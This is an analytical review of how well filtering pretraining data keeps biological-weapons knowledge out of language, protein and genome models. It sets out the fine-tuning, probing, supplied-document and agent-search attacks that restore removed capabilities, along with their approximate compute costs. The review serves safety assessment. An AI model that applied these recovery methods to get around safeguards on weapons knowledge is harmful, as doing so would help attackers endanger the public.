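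The more direct tests support the finding that filtering worked. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. The judge marked the token-filtered models' answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and a twentieth as often in the worst case. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model's answer did link botulism to contaminated food.

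Open-ended answers like these are harder to get right by a shortcut, and they let an assessor see what kind of mistake a model makes. Someone seeking help with a weapon would get none from the model that blamed social media, but might get a useful start from one that knew the general subject and got the details wrong.

Two of the study's findings would help an assessor decide what to ask a developer about its filter. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. A developer that filtered only the last phase of training should therefore not rely on results from models trained entirely on filtered data.

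### Whether filtering works on larger models

Rathi and Radford found that both token and document filtering became more effective as their models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend for data filtering in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The paper uses filtering as a comparison for its main subject, a method that trains a separate part of the network for each hazardous subject so that a developer can remove that part later.

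"More effective" here means that the gap between the filtered model and its unfiltered twin widens. The filtered model can still get better at the hazardous task as it grows, as long as its twin improves faster. The clearest numbers come from protein models, which are trained on protein sequences rather than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins with laboratory measurements, using a score where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones.

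The filtered models still improved, though only 36% as much as their unfiltered twins. For someone worried about what a filtered model can do, its own score matters more than the gap between it and a twin that nobody will release. A developer that reports only the gap could say its filter was working better even as each new model became more useful to an attacker.

Maiwald and colleagues also show that an average can hide a gap in the protection. In their largest model, filtering lowered the model's agreement with laboratory measurements by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral datasets. Most of this drop came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where agreement fell by 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018. An assessor should therefore ask for results on each hazard separately.

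Nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger language models. Rathi and Radford suggest that it might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that get past the filter. They call for studies of models with more than 7 billion parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* models are just below that size, and they are weaker than expected for their size because the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open-weight model that is slightly larger, scored 64.6% on the corrected multiple-choice test, against about 43% for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. A filter that works on a model with modest knowledge of biology may work less well on one that was trained on far more text and can infer more from what is left.

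### From test scores to real capability

Even a perfect multiple-choice test would measure only whether a model recognises facts. Making a biological weapon would also involve planning, choosing between methods, and working out why an experiment failed. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that WMDP-Bio does not measure these abilities, some of which may depend on using tools or interpreting images.

Researchers use such tests because the facts and the abilities usually go together. A person who can answer hard questions about virology is more likely to be able to do it, and the same is probably true of most models. Filtering may weaken this connection. If a filter removes the facts in the benchmark but leaves enough general biology to reason from, the score will fall further than the model's real usefulness. The score could also overstate that usefulness, because a model might still recognise correct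 answers from their wording but be unable to explain any step of a procedure.

A new set of questions would help with the first problem. Experts who have not seen the blocklist or the papers behind it should write the questions and include topics the developer did not think to filter. If the model does as badly on these questions as on the original benchmark, the filter probably removed the subject as a whole. If it does much better, the original benchmark overstated how much the filter removed.

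Written answers to open questions would help with the second, if experts mark them. An automatic judge may detect an obvious error, such as the claim that social media causes botulism, but it could miss an error in a laboratory procedure that would make the procedure fail. Longer tasks, such as finding the mistake in a harmless experiment that uses the same techniques, would come closer to testing what an attacker needs.

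Assessors with access to the weights can also look for knowledge that the model does not express. They train a probe, a small program that tries to extract specific information from the model's internal signals. Wei and colleagues used probes on biological models and concluded that adversaries may be able to recover harmful capabilities this way even after filtering. But a successful probe may show only that a model recognises a subject as unfamiliar, not that it knows much about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical words almost as well as the unfiltered one, yet those trained with token filtering struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

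If a filtered model does better than expected, the developer can try to trace the result to particular training text. *Bergson* (2026) describes software for this and tests it on the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, after further training on 130 million tokens, mostly about biological threats. Removing the tokens the software picked out harmed the model's performance on the biological questions 21 times as much as removing tokens at random. The same approach might show whether a higher-than-expected score came from hazardous documents the filter missed or from ordinary biology, but this would require searching the original training data, which contains thousands of times as much text.

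The most direct test would measure uplift, the help a model adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers could ask three groups to plan the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, one using the filtered model, one using an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and one using only the usual reference books. If people with the filtered model did no better than people with the books, a low benchmark score would be much more convincing evidence that the knowledge is missing.

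## Measuring the cost of putting the knowledge back

Someone who has a filtered model's weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Critics who call filtering brittle mean that this is easy, but a customer comparing two models needs to know how easy, preferably as a price. That price should cover accurate documents, computing time, and some skill in using them.

Researchers have two ways to measure how hard it is to put the knowledge back. Some give the attack a fixed amount of resources, use all of it, and report how much of the lost ability returned. Others set a target, usually the performance of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and report the resources needed to reach it. The same model can look robust by the first method and fragile by the second.

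### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

*Deep Ignorance* limited this fine-tuning to two passes through 24,453 papers about biological threats, the collection behind its blocklist. The models read 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights after a small batch of text. EleutherAI's article on *Deep Ignorance* describes this as a more potent attack than training away refusals. Fine-tuning on the papers supplies the missing knowledge, whereas removing refusals only makes a model willing to use what it already has.

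The filtered models' scores on the biological questions rose during the attack but were still below the unfiltered model's at the end. *Deep Ignorance* lists ten earlier studies that attacked safeguards on biological knowledge in language models of at least a billion parameters, and the longest attack among them ran for 3,000 steps. Most safeguards added to a finished model failed long before 3,000 steps, usually within several hundred and sometimes within a few dozen. The team therefore estimates that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to attack as these methods, including circuit breaking.

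Training on Wikipedia for just as long undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. This training needs no hazardous documents, and an honest customer could undo circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

Filtering does not make every kind of behaviour hard to restore. The team attacked a smaller model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps, it had resisted the attack only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart. The team suspects that filtering protects against the return of precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not of general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

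### Pricing the attack

The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. Maiwald and colleagues, writing in October 2026, priced H200s at $5 an hour and H100s at $4. At those rates, the attacks cost $170, while training one of the models from scratch, which took about 15,600 processor-hours on H100s, would cost about $62,500. The attacks therefore cost about 0.3% as much as the training.

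Even $170 may be too high, because the team ran the attack four times on each model and the 17 hours could refer to one run or to all four. Maiwald and colleagues assume it was all four, and estimate that a single run in which every weight can change would take about 10 processor-hours, or $50. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens require about 12.6 billion billion operations (12.6 exaFLOPs). An H100 running at about a third of its top speed would take a little over 10 hours to do them.

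In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, an attack costing somewhere between $50 and $170 partly reversed the safeguard, but the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one when the attack ended. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that the safeguard could be reversed for less than $100, as they conclude.

A more determined attacker could easily spend more. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Doubling the length of the attack would add at most $170, but nobody knows how much training on the same papers a third and fourth time would help.

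Surviving this attack also does not establish the minimum cost of restoring the knowledge. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* were meant to be as strong as possible, but the paper expects other methods to recover more. A better method might restore more knowledge in 2,000 steps than these did in 10,000. A developer that reports resistance to 10,000 steps has therefore shown that one attack failed at that budget, not how much an attacker could recover with the same money. Still, a stated budget is more useful than none. *Deep Ignorance* notes that OpenAI's safety report on its gpt-oss models described extensive fine-tuning attacks without giving the number of examples or steps, so outsiders cannot compare the two tests.

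The documents probably cost more than the computing. The *Deep Ignorance* team used a ready-made collection from the WMDP benchmark, whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and test questions. That sum covers hacking as well as biology, so it overstates the cost of the biology papers alone. The team guesses that an attacker might need substantial help from experts and have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, more than a hundred times the cost of the computing.

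The collection also matched the test unusually well because it includes the papers that experts used to write the questions. A real attacker has no such guide to which documents matter, and the ones that raise a test score may not help anyone carry out an experiment. *Deep Ignorance* does not establish how the effort spent collecting documents relates to the damage they can do.

The skill these attacks require is the hardest part to estimate. Experienced researchers ran all of them, and the quoted costs leave out their wages and any failed attempts. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some people who might want to restore a model's knowledge don't yet know how to fine-tune one. But computing is cheap enough to allow for mistakes, since ten failed runs at $170 each would cost $1,700.

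### Protein models that recovered fully

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues. The study set a target instead of a budget. Models of all five sizes trained on the same amount of data, about 315 billion tokens from a public database of about 50 million protein sequences.

They tried four filters. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.1%. At 3 billion parameters they tested only the two widest filters, because training is expensive.

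For the attack, they fine-tuned the models on the 434,907 viral sequences in the database. One test asked the models to fill in hidden parts of viral proteins, and another asked them to predict the effects of mutations. They counted an ability as recovered when the filtered model matched or beat its unfiltered counterpart. They usually checked every 500 steps, so the amount of training needed for each recovery is a range between two checks.

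| Model size (parameters) | Cost to recover filling in hidden parts | Cost to recover predicting mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | about $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Maiwald and colleagues give the range of $47 to $79 themselves. The other figures come from converting their counts of arithmetic operations at the same rate of $4 an hour.

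The figure of about $80 in the study's summary is the top of the range for the most expensive group, unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, which are not the ones most people worry about. It is therefore a poor guide to the cost of restoring abilities relevant to human disease. In the models with 650 million parameters, restoring performance cost $14 to $15 on the most expensive group, $4 to $6 on pathogens that appear on government control lists, and no more than $2 on influenza A and the remaining human viruses, where performance had returned by the first check.

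Average agreement with 45 sets of laboratory measurements returned to the unfiltered model's level, but agreement with some sets remained up to 0.136 lower on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The restored models also became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, though this loss was less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored part of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, but the same training closed only 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

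This result need not conflict with the *Deep Ignorance* test in which Wikipedia text had no effect, because the two kinds of harmless data are very different. General Wikipedia articles have little to do with biological threats, while the measurements, though from other proteins, taught the protein model the same skill that the test required. A closer equivalent for a language model would be fine-tuning on ordinary laboratory methods. A developer that claims its model withstands harmless fine-tuning should say whether it tried this.

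The true cost could be higher or lower than the study's estimate. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. They also stopped at 150,000 steps, while the original version of this model trained for 500,000. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so restoring the knowledge to more fully trained models might cost more. But the researchers tried only one kind of attack and suggest that cheaper ones may exist. They left out the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the data is public.

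### How far recovery spreads in a genome model

Wei and colleagues built BioRiskEval, a set of tests for models of genetic sequences, and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Their quickest recovery, in which the model learned to predict a held-back viral species from its close relatives, took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3. They got this result for two species, a papillomavirus and a herpesvirus.

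The attack worked much less well when the training data came from more distant relatives of the missing viruses. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the level above species, and trained on other genera in the same family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's errors on the missing papillomaviruses by about 20%. The model still predicted them less well than harmless sequences. For the herpesviruses, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker with data on a close relative of the target virus may therefore need only a few dollars, while one with data only on distant relatives may spend much more and still fail.

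Fine-tuning the model on a broad range of human viruses took 28.9 H100-hours and cost about $116. It raised the average correlation between the model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but close to the score of an unfiltered protein model.

People outside the company or institute that trained a model cannot easily build an unfiltered version of it. Wei and colleagues had no such version of Evo 2, so they compared it with a different model or with its own performance on harmless sequences. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), which also reports improving Evo 2's performance by fine-tuning it on excluded viral genomes, has the same problem. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, it is unclear how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so these studies cannot show what share of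 the lost performance fine-tuning restored.

Wei and colleagues used probes to get useful predictions from Evo 2 without changing its weights. They trained one probe on the measured effects of 5,600 viral mutations, and it predicted the effects of about 148,000 others roughly as well as a model trained without filtering. They base their warning about probes partly on this result.

Part of this result may have a less worrying explanation. The probe was trained on measurements of viral mutations, which gave it information about viruses that the filter had removed. Evo 2 may have contributed only general information about genes that also applies to viruses. The outcome for an attacker is the same, since a probe takes very little computing. The main difficulty is getting thousands of laboratory measurements, and researchers have already published them for many human viruses.

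### Filtering compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford compared their medical filters with RMU, an unlearning method that alters a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal signals. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an otherwise identical unfiltered model at predicting medical text, using the learning rate that got it there fastest.

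*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes filtering as ten times more robust than unlearning, but this applies only to token removal, the strongest form of filtering. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as much after token masking, and only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's study remove whole documents, so a developer that uses a similar filter should not cite the tenfold figure.

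An advantage of 1.5 times is also hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage that *Deep Ignorance* reports for document filtering. The studies differed in their subjects, their methods of altering the finished model, and their filters. *Deep Ignorance* set its filter to remove too much rather than risk missing hazardous text, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones. A document filter that leaves more of the subject behind would be easier to undo, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

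Before the fine-tuning attack, the unlearned model had a much higher prediction error on medicine than the filtered models. Its error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while theirs fell gradually. A finished model's low score is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning is needed to raise it.

### Why the findings differ

*Deep Ignorance* calls filtering tamper-resistant and Maiwald and colleagues call it "not durable", though the attacks they report used similar amounts of computing. The filtered language model withstood an attack that used about 12.6 exaFLOPs, and the attack that fully restored the largest protein model used between 14 and 24. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 12.6, they could have reported that their largest model had not fully recovered its ability to fill in viral proteins.

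| Attack | Data supplied | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, language model | Papers on biological threats | Partial recovery, below the unfiltered twin | $50 to $170 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest protein model | All the viral sequences in the database | Matched the unfiltered twin | $47 to $79 |
| Wei and colleagues, held-back species | Related species | Matched performance on harmless sequences | About $3 |
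| Wei and colleagues, mutation effects | A range of human viruses | Approached a different, unfiltered model | About $116 |

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to compare the cost with. Withstanding 10,000 steps of training is a great improvement over circuit breaking, which fails after far less, but $170 is very little for a small criminal group. A developer can truthfully announce the improvement over circuit breaking, but a customer deciding whether the model is safe needs to compare the cost with an attacker's budget.

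The attackers also had different shares of the missing data. In the protein study, they had every viral sequence that the filters had removed. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 34 million web documents, and the attackers restored 24,453 papers, fewer than one for every thousand documents removed. Most of the 34 million were probably harmless, so the attack restored a larger share of the hazardous knowledge than this ratio suggests. Still, a filter that also removes much of the surrounding science leaves the attacker more to replace. The genome results are consistent with this, since Evo 2 easily recovered a missing species but barely recovered a missing genus.

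Data left out of training is also easier to collect for protein and genome models than for language models. Public databases store sequences in a standard form and label each with the virus it came from, so collecting the missing ones mostly means downloading them. The knowledge missing from a language model is scattered through papers, manuals and lecture notes of uneven quality, and someone has to judge which are relevant and correct.

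Controlling access to data could make filtering more durable. Maiwald and colleagues found that, in models with 650 million parameters, removing some viral families from the training data did little harm to predictions for the families that remained, so the models had learned little about one family from the others. If attackers could not get data on the family they wanted, data on other families might be a poor substitute. The researchers describe this as encouraging for proposals to restrict access to the most dangerous sequences. Such restrictions would help less with knowledge that is already in thousands of published articles.

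The tests measured how well models answered exam questions, predicted missing text or sequences, and agreed with laboratory results, not whether they had regained the ability to cause harm. A protein model that matches its unfiltered twin on these tests has regained what the filter removed, but the twin may not have been dangerous. Conversely, a language model may already know the few facts that a particular attacker lacks even if it still scores below its twin on an exam.

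### Whether larger models cost more to restore

Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery rises with model size, and suggest that it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. A 20-fold increase in size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, made restoring the first ability 32 to 83 times as expensive. If another 20-fold increase had the same effect, restoring a protein model with 60 billion parameters would cost about $1,500 to $6,500. This is a guess from a handful of models, but at that price the attack would be too expensive for a casual user, while an organised group could easily afford it.

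Restoring the filtered knowledge takes more computation for a larger model, partly because each token passes through more weights. Maiwald and colleagues report that their largest model takes 4.1 times as much computation per token as their 650-million-parameter model. They also say that larger models need more tokens to recover, because filtering leaves them further behind their unfiltered twins, and this outweighs their faster learning.

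The figures support the claim about tokens less firmly than the claim about compute. Dividing the largest model's 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, while the 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1 to 4.6, so the larger model may have needed more data, the same amount, or less. The evidence is clearer for mutation effects, where the same calculation gives 1.2 to 1.7 for the larger model and 0.6 to 1.2 for the smaller.

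Rathi and Radford found that restoring the lost ability took a smaller share of the original training as their language models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share, and noted the apparent conflict. Much of it may come from how each team trained its models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, so a rising share means a rising amount of data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, and their largest used about 900 times as much computation as their smallest. If the share needed for recovery fell to a tenth over that range, the amount of computation needed would still rise 90-fold.

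Both studies are therefore consistent with the dollar cost of restoring the knowledge rising with model size. They give less reason to expect that cost to keep up with the model's value to an attacker or with what the developer spent on training it. If Rathi and Radford's trend continues, restoring the knowledge to a large language model will become increasingly cheap compared with building the model.

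The number of documents an attacker needs may matter more than either trend. If collecting them costs tens of thousands of dollars and the computing costs a few hundred, even a tenfold rise in the computing bill would raise the total only modestly. Restoring the knowledge to a larger model might cost less overall if that model could learn the same facts from half as many papers. To test this, researchers would have to attack filtered language models of several sizes, using document collections that vary in size and quality, and report how much knowledge each combination restored.

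## Testing the model with documents, search tools and reasoning

An attacker can also leave a filtered model's weights unchanged and supply the missing knowledge in its context, which the model draws on as well as its weights when it answers. The context is the text given to the model, such as the user's question, pasted documents and web search results.

Supplying a document takes much less skill than fine-tuning and requires no graphics processors or training data. Filtering does little to stop a model from using the document. Models learn how to find answers in a passage and apply instructions to new cases from documents on every subject, and a filter for virology leaves nearly all of those documents in place.

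### The open-book test

The *Deep Ignorance* team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, drawn from the collection used to build its blocklist. The team told Claude to write questions that experts could answer from memory, that other people would find hard, and that anyone would find trivial with the abstract. The tested models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

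When given the abstracts, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The missing text itself made the difference, since the filtered models had largely withstood a different attack that showed them 16 solved questions beforehand. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail the open-book questions. But Kyle O'Brien, who led the study's filtering work, acknowledged in his online posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that none of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

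The open-book test is easy because each abstract contained the answer, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson who had read it. A model that passed had saved its user about a minute of reading. A real attacker has to find the useful papers among thousands, notice which are wrong or out of date, combine several of them and adapt the result to the equipment at hand. The test shows that a filtered model can use a fact it didn't learn in training, but it doesn't show how much the model would help with the rest of that work.

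A harder test could give the filtered model and its unfiltered twin the same folder of several hundred papers, only a few of them relevant and some contradicting each other, and ask each for a harmless plan that no single paper contains. People understand technical papers better when they already know the field, and the same may be true of models. If so, the filtered model would do worse than its twin on this test, even though the two perform similarly on single abstracts.

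*Deep Ignorance* points out that the weakness could be useful in a model that the developer hosts. The developer could attach a database of restricted material only to the accounts of trusted researchers. The vaccine researcher would then have access that the terrorist lacks, which filtering alone cannot achieve. This protects only material that other users can't find with an ordinary search.

### Anthropic's reasons for choosing classifiers

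Anthropic published an encouraging experiment on filtering in 2025, but decided not to rely on the method to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company (and is not the Wei of the Evo 2 study), explained the decision on X. He granted that filtering has an unusual advantage, because if a model contains no useful information about a weapon, the company need not worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights.

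According to Wei, Anthropic found that removing only the text directly about these weapons had fairly small effects on what its models could do in those fields. Broader filters had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would make the model much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk was worth it.

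Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research and rely less on what they learned in training. The company preferred its classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak. He limited this judgement to chemical and biological weapons and accepted that filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

Wei gave no test scores, and his account is compatible with the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues. The 33% cut they reported was a fall of less than three percentage points, which someone else could fairly call small. The two accounts also need not conflict over how much filtering harms a model's useful abilities. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of harmless chemistry and biology, but Wei was describing a much broader filter, the kind he thought a real reduction in risk would require.

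Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 loosely fits his account. *Deep Ignorance* lists Anthropic among the developers that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, citing the safety report on Opus 4 and its sister model. Anthropic still could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce such weapons. It did not describe its filter in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether a better one would have changed that conclusion.

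O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied in 2026 that he welcomed the account but that the evidence was too limited to change anyone's mind either way. He asked how much dangerous capability the filters had removed and how much related knowledge they had removed with it. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or something more careful, and whether its tests were exam questions or long practical tasks written by experts. Finally, he wondered whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

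O'Brien also asked about two ways to limit the damage. A developer can replace each removed document with a harmless one from a neighbouring subject, and O'Brien reported that adding general biology this way prevented most of the loss of ordinary knowledge in his own project. A developer can also fine-tune the finished model on extra safe data. Without knowing whether Anthropic tried either method, nobody can say how much of the damage to the model's scientific ability was avoidable.

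O'Brien's filtered model kept most of its score on school and college biology, but scientists who use Anthropic's models work well beyond that level. A filter could leave textbook knowledge intact and still remove much of what a working virologist needs.

In response, he proposed training two models. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered data, use one copy for a general model available to nearly all users, and train a second copy on the removed material too. Only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use the second model. Since they would no longer depend on the general model, the developer could filter its training data more broadly.

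This answers Wei's objection about science better than his objection about tools. Even a perfectly filtered general model can read a paper online. A company that hosts its model can use classifiers to watch for this, and O'Brien's last point was that Wei's reasoning depends on that option, which the developer of an open-weight model does not have. Even if Wei was right about Anthropic's products, that does not show that filtering is a poor choice for a model that anyone can download.

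The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is consistent with the small effects that Wei reported from narrow filters. However, the report compares knowledge with behaviour, and does not address how finely a developer can divide a single science into a part to keep and a part to remove.

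### Working the missing knowledge out

A capable enough model might not need a document. One reader replied to O'Brien's announcement of the study by arguing that a model with a general knowledge of physics and chemistry could reconstruct what a filter had removed. Even if the model had no instructions for a bomb, a user could ask it for a compact device that releases a great deal of energy in under a second.

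The reader conceded that this resembles invention, which language models had been bad at. But it may be easier than true invention, because ordinary text contains "shadows" of the missing subject, such as engineering principles and the news reports and novels that mention bombs. The only complete remedies the reader saw were to remove general science from the training data or to weaken the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for legitimate work.

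People invented every existing weapon without being able to read about it first, so the knowledge can in principle be derived. But they also had laboratories and years of failed experiments. A model working only from general knowledge lacks the results of those experiments, and some knowledge consists almost entirely of such results.

Two sample questions from the WMDP-Bio benchmark show the difference. One asks which mutations researchers observed in a particular animal experiment, and someone who had not seen the results could only guess. The other asks for a difficulty in building a laboratory system for large viruses and a possible way round it, which a good biologist might work out.

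Rosati and colleagues make a related point using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If a filter removes every harmful document, the mutual information between those documents and the model's weights is zero, so you can learn nothing about those documents from the weights. But safe documents can still help the model do the harmful task.

None of this shows how often reconstruction succeeds. Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved. They cite several studies in which language models were surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, will need increasingly extensive filtering.

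### Experiments on reconstruction

Maiwald and colleagues made the closest measurements on a filtered biological model. Their filtered protein models got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew larger and after fine-tuning on non-viral mutations. The models clearly learned something about the removed subject from harmless data. But predicting a mutation's effect is a single skill that carries over from one protein to another, whereas designing a weapon takes many different steps.

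*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The cutoff acts as an extremely broad filter, since it excludes everything written about digital computers and how to program them. The researchers showed models of this kind a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

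The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, one model produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily as the models grew.

This is evidence that models, at least those of this size, can't easily reconstruct knowledge missing from their training data. But it may understate what a filtered modern model could do. Poor scans of old books slow down learning, and a reader in 1930 had access to almost none of the science related to computing, whereas a filter for biological weapons leaves in most of modern biology, including any clues it contains about the weapons.

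The experiment also shows why leaked knowledge can be hard to tell from reasoning. The team used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters still knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These are recognisable as leaks because the model could not plausibly have predicted them. But if a missed document contained a fact about chemistry, an assessor could easily think the model had worked it out.

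A model may also appear to solve a problem when it has only recognised it from its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names in place, but in only 48% with every name disguised, which is about what guessing would give.

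The exception was relativity, where the model scored 100% even with the names disguised, because anyone who has read about the theory can recognise the algebra of its central formula. Tests of whether a filtered model can reconstruct what was removed therefore need to disguise more than the names. Blocklist filters can also miss such formulas, since a document can contain one without using any of the listed terms.

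*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a more direct attempt at rediscovery. The developer trained a model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then on physics texts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, was then used to make the model reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. But whoever chose those observations already knew that they had led to new physics. A scientist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles, and an attacker with a filtered model might have to make a similar selection.

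*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test. Researchers would remove a mathematical result from a model, along with the other statements that lead directly to it, and then ask the model to derive the result again. A proof-checking program would verify the answer and reject a proof that only looked correct. The paper reports no results from such a test. Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker. The only sure way to verify a derived laboratory procedure is to carry it out, which researchers cannot do with a dangerous one. They could instead use a harmless procedure of similar difficulty.

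Image generators can combine harmless elements into something a filter was meant to prevent. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image models on collections from which a classifier had removed every picture it flagged as unsafe, and in one set of runs 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. Further training on only safe pictures raised the figure to 25.3%. *No Safe Dose* argues that these unsafe outputs did not come from pictures the classifier had missed. A clean dataset is therefore not proof of a clean model, although a model cannot work out the outcome of an experiment by combining familiar parts, as it can with an unsafe picture.

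These results support a modest version of the reader's objection. Models do infer some things about a removed subject, and larger models infer more. None of these studies measured how much of a hazard a large language model could work out by reasoning after the hazard was filtered from its training data. Until someone does, nobody can cite the poor programming of a 1930 model as evidence that a developer's much larger model is safe, or the reader's bomb as evidence that filtering has failed.

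### O'Brien's change of mind about search

A model with a search tool has less need to reconstruct information that was left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* warned in 2025 that search could undermine filtering wherever the harmful information is easy to find. A footnote played down the problem on the grounds that an attacker whose model can search the web can also search it directly, so the model is likely to add little.

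Uplift is what the model adds to what a person could do alone. If someone could find a fact in a published paper in ten minutes and a model finds it in one, the model has saved them nine minutes but hasn't enabled anything they couldn't already do. On this view, the open-book result shows a gap in the filter that allows little harm.

In autumn 2026 O'Brien withdrew the argument. He wrote that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025, which mostly answered questions. By 2026 he was using agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and acting on the results. He already knew how to code and had every search tool he wanted, yet a group of Claude agents that ran his experiments around the clock helped him tremendously.

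His example separates help with finding facts from help with using them, which the footnote had treated as one. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, 10 to find the relevant facts and 90 to use them. A chatbot that has memorised the facts saves at most the 10 hours, and filtering can remove that saving. An agent might also do 60 of the other 90 hours of work. If the developer has filtered the facts out, the person still saves about 70 hours, because the agent can look them up itself.

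In the scenario the footnote describes, supplying the missing text defeats the filter, but the model offers little uplift anyway. In O'Brien's later example, the uplift is large and comes mostly from general skill, which no filter for a particular hazard removes. This makes the same open-book result much more worrying. O'Brien concluded that the paper had been too optimistic and should have stressed that filtering is not enough when attackers have the model's weights. He also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

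His evidence is one person's experience of programming, where agents are most useful. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds. Someone growing a virus has to wait days for a result and needs practical skill and the right materials. The reversal is therefore most persuasive for hacking. For biological weapons, it applies to planning, searching the literature and interpreting results, but has little bearing on the laboratory work.

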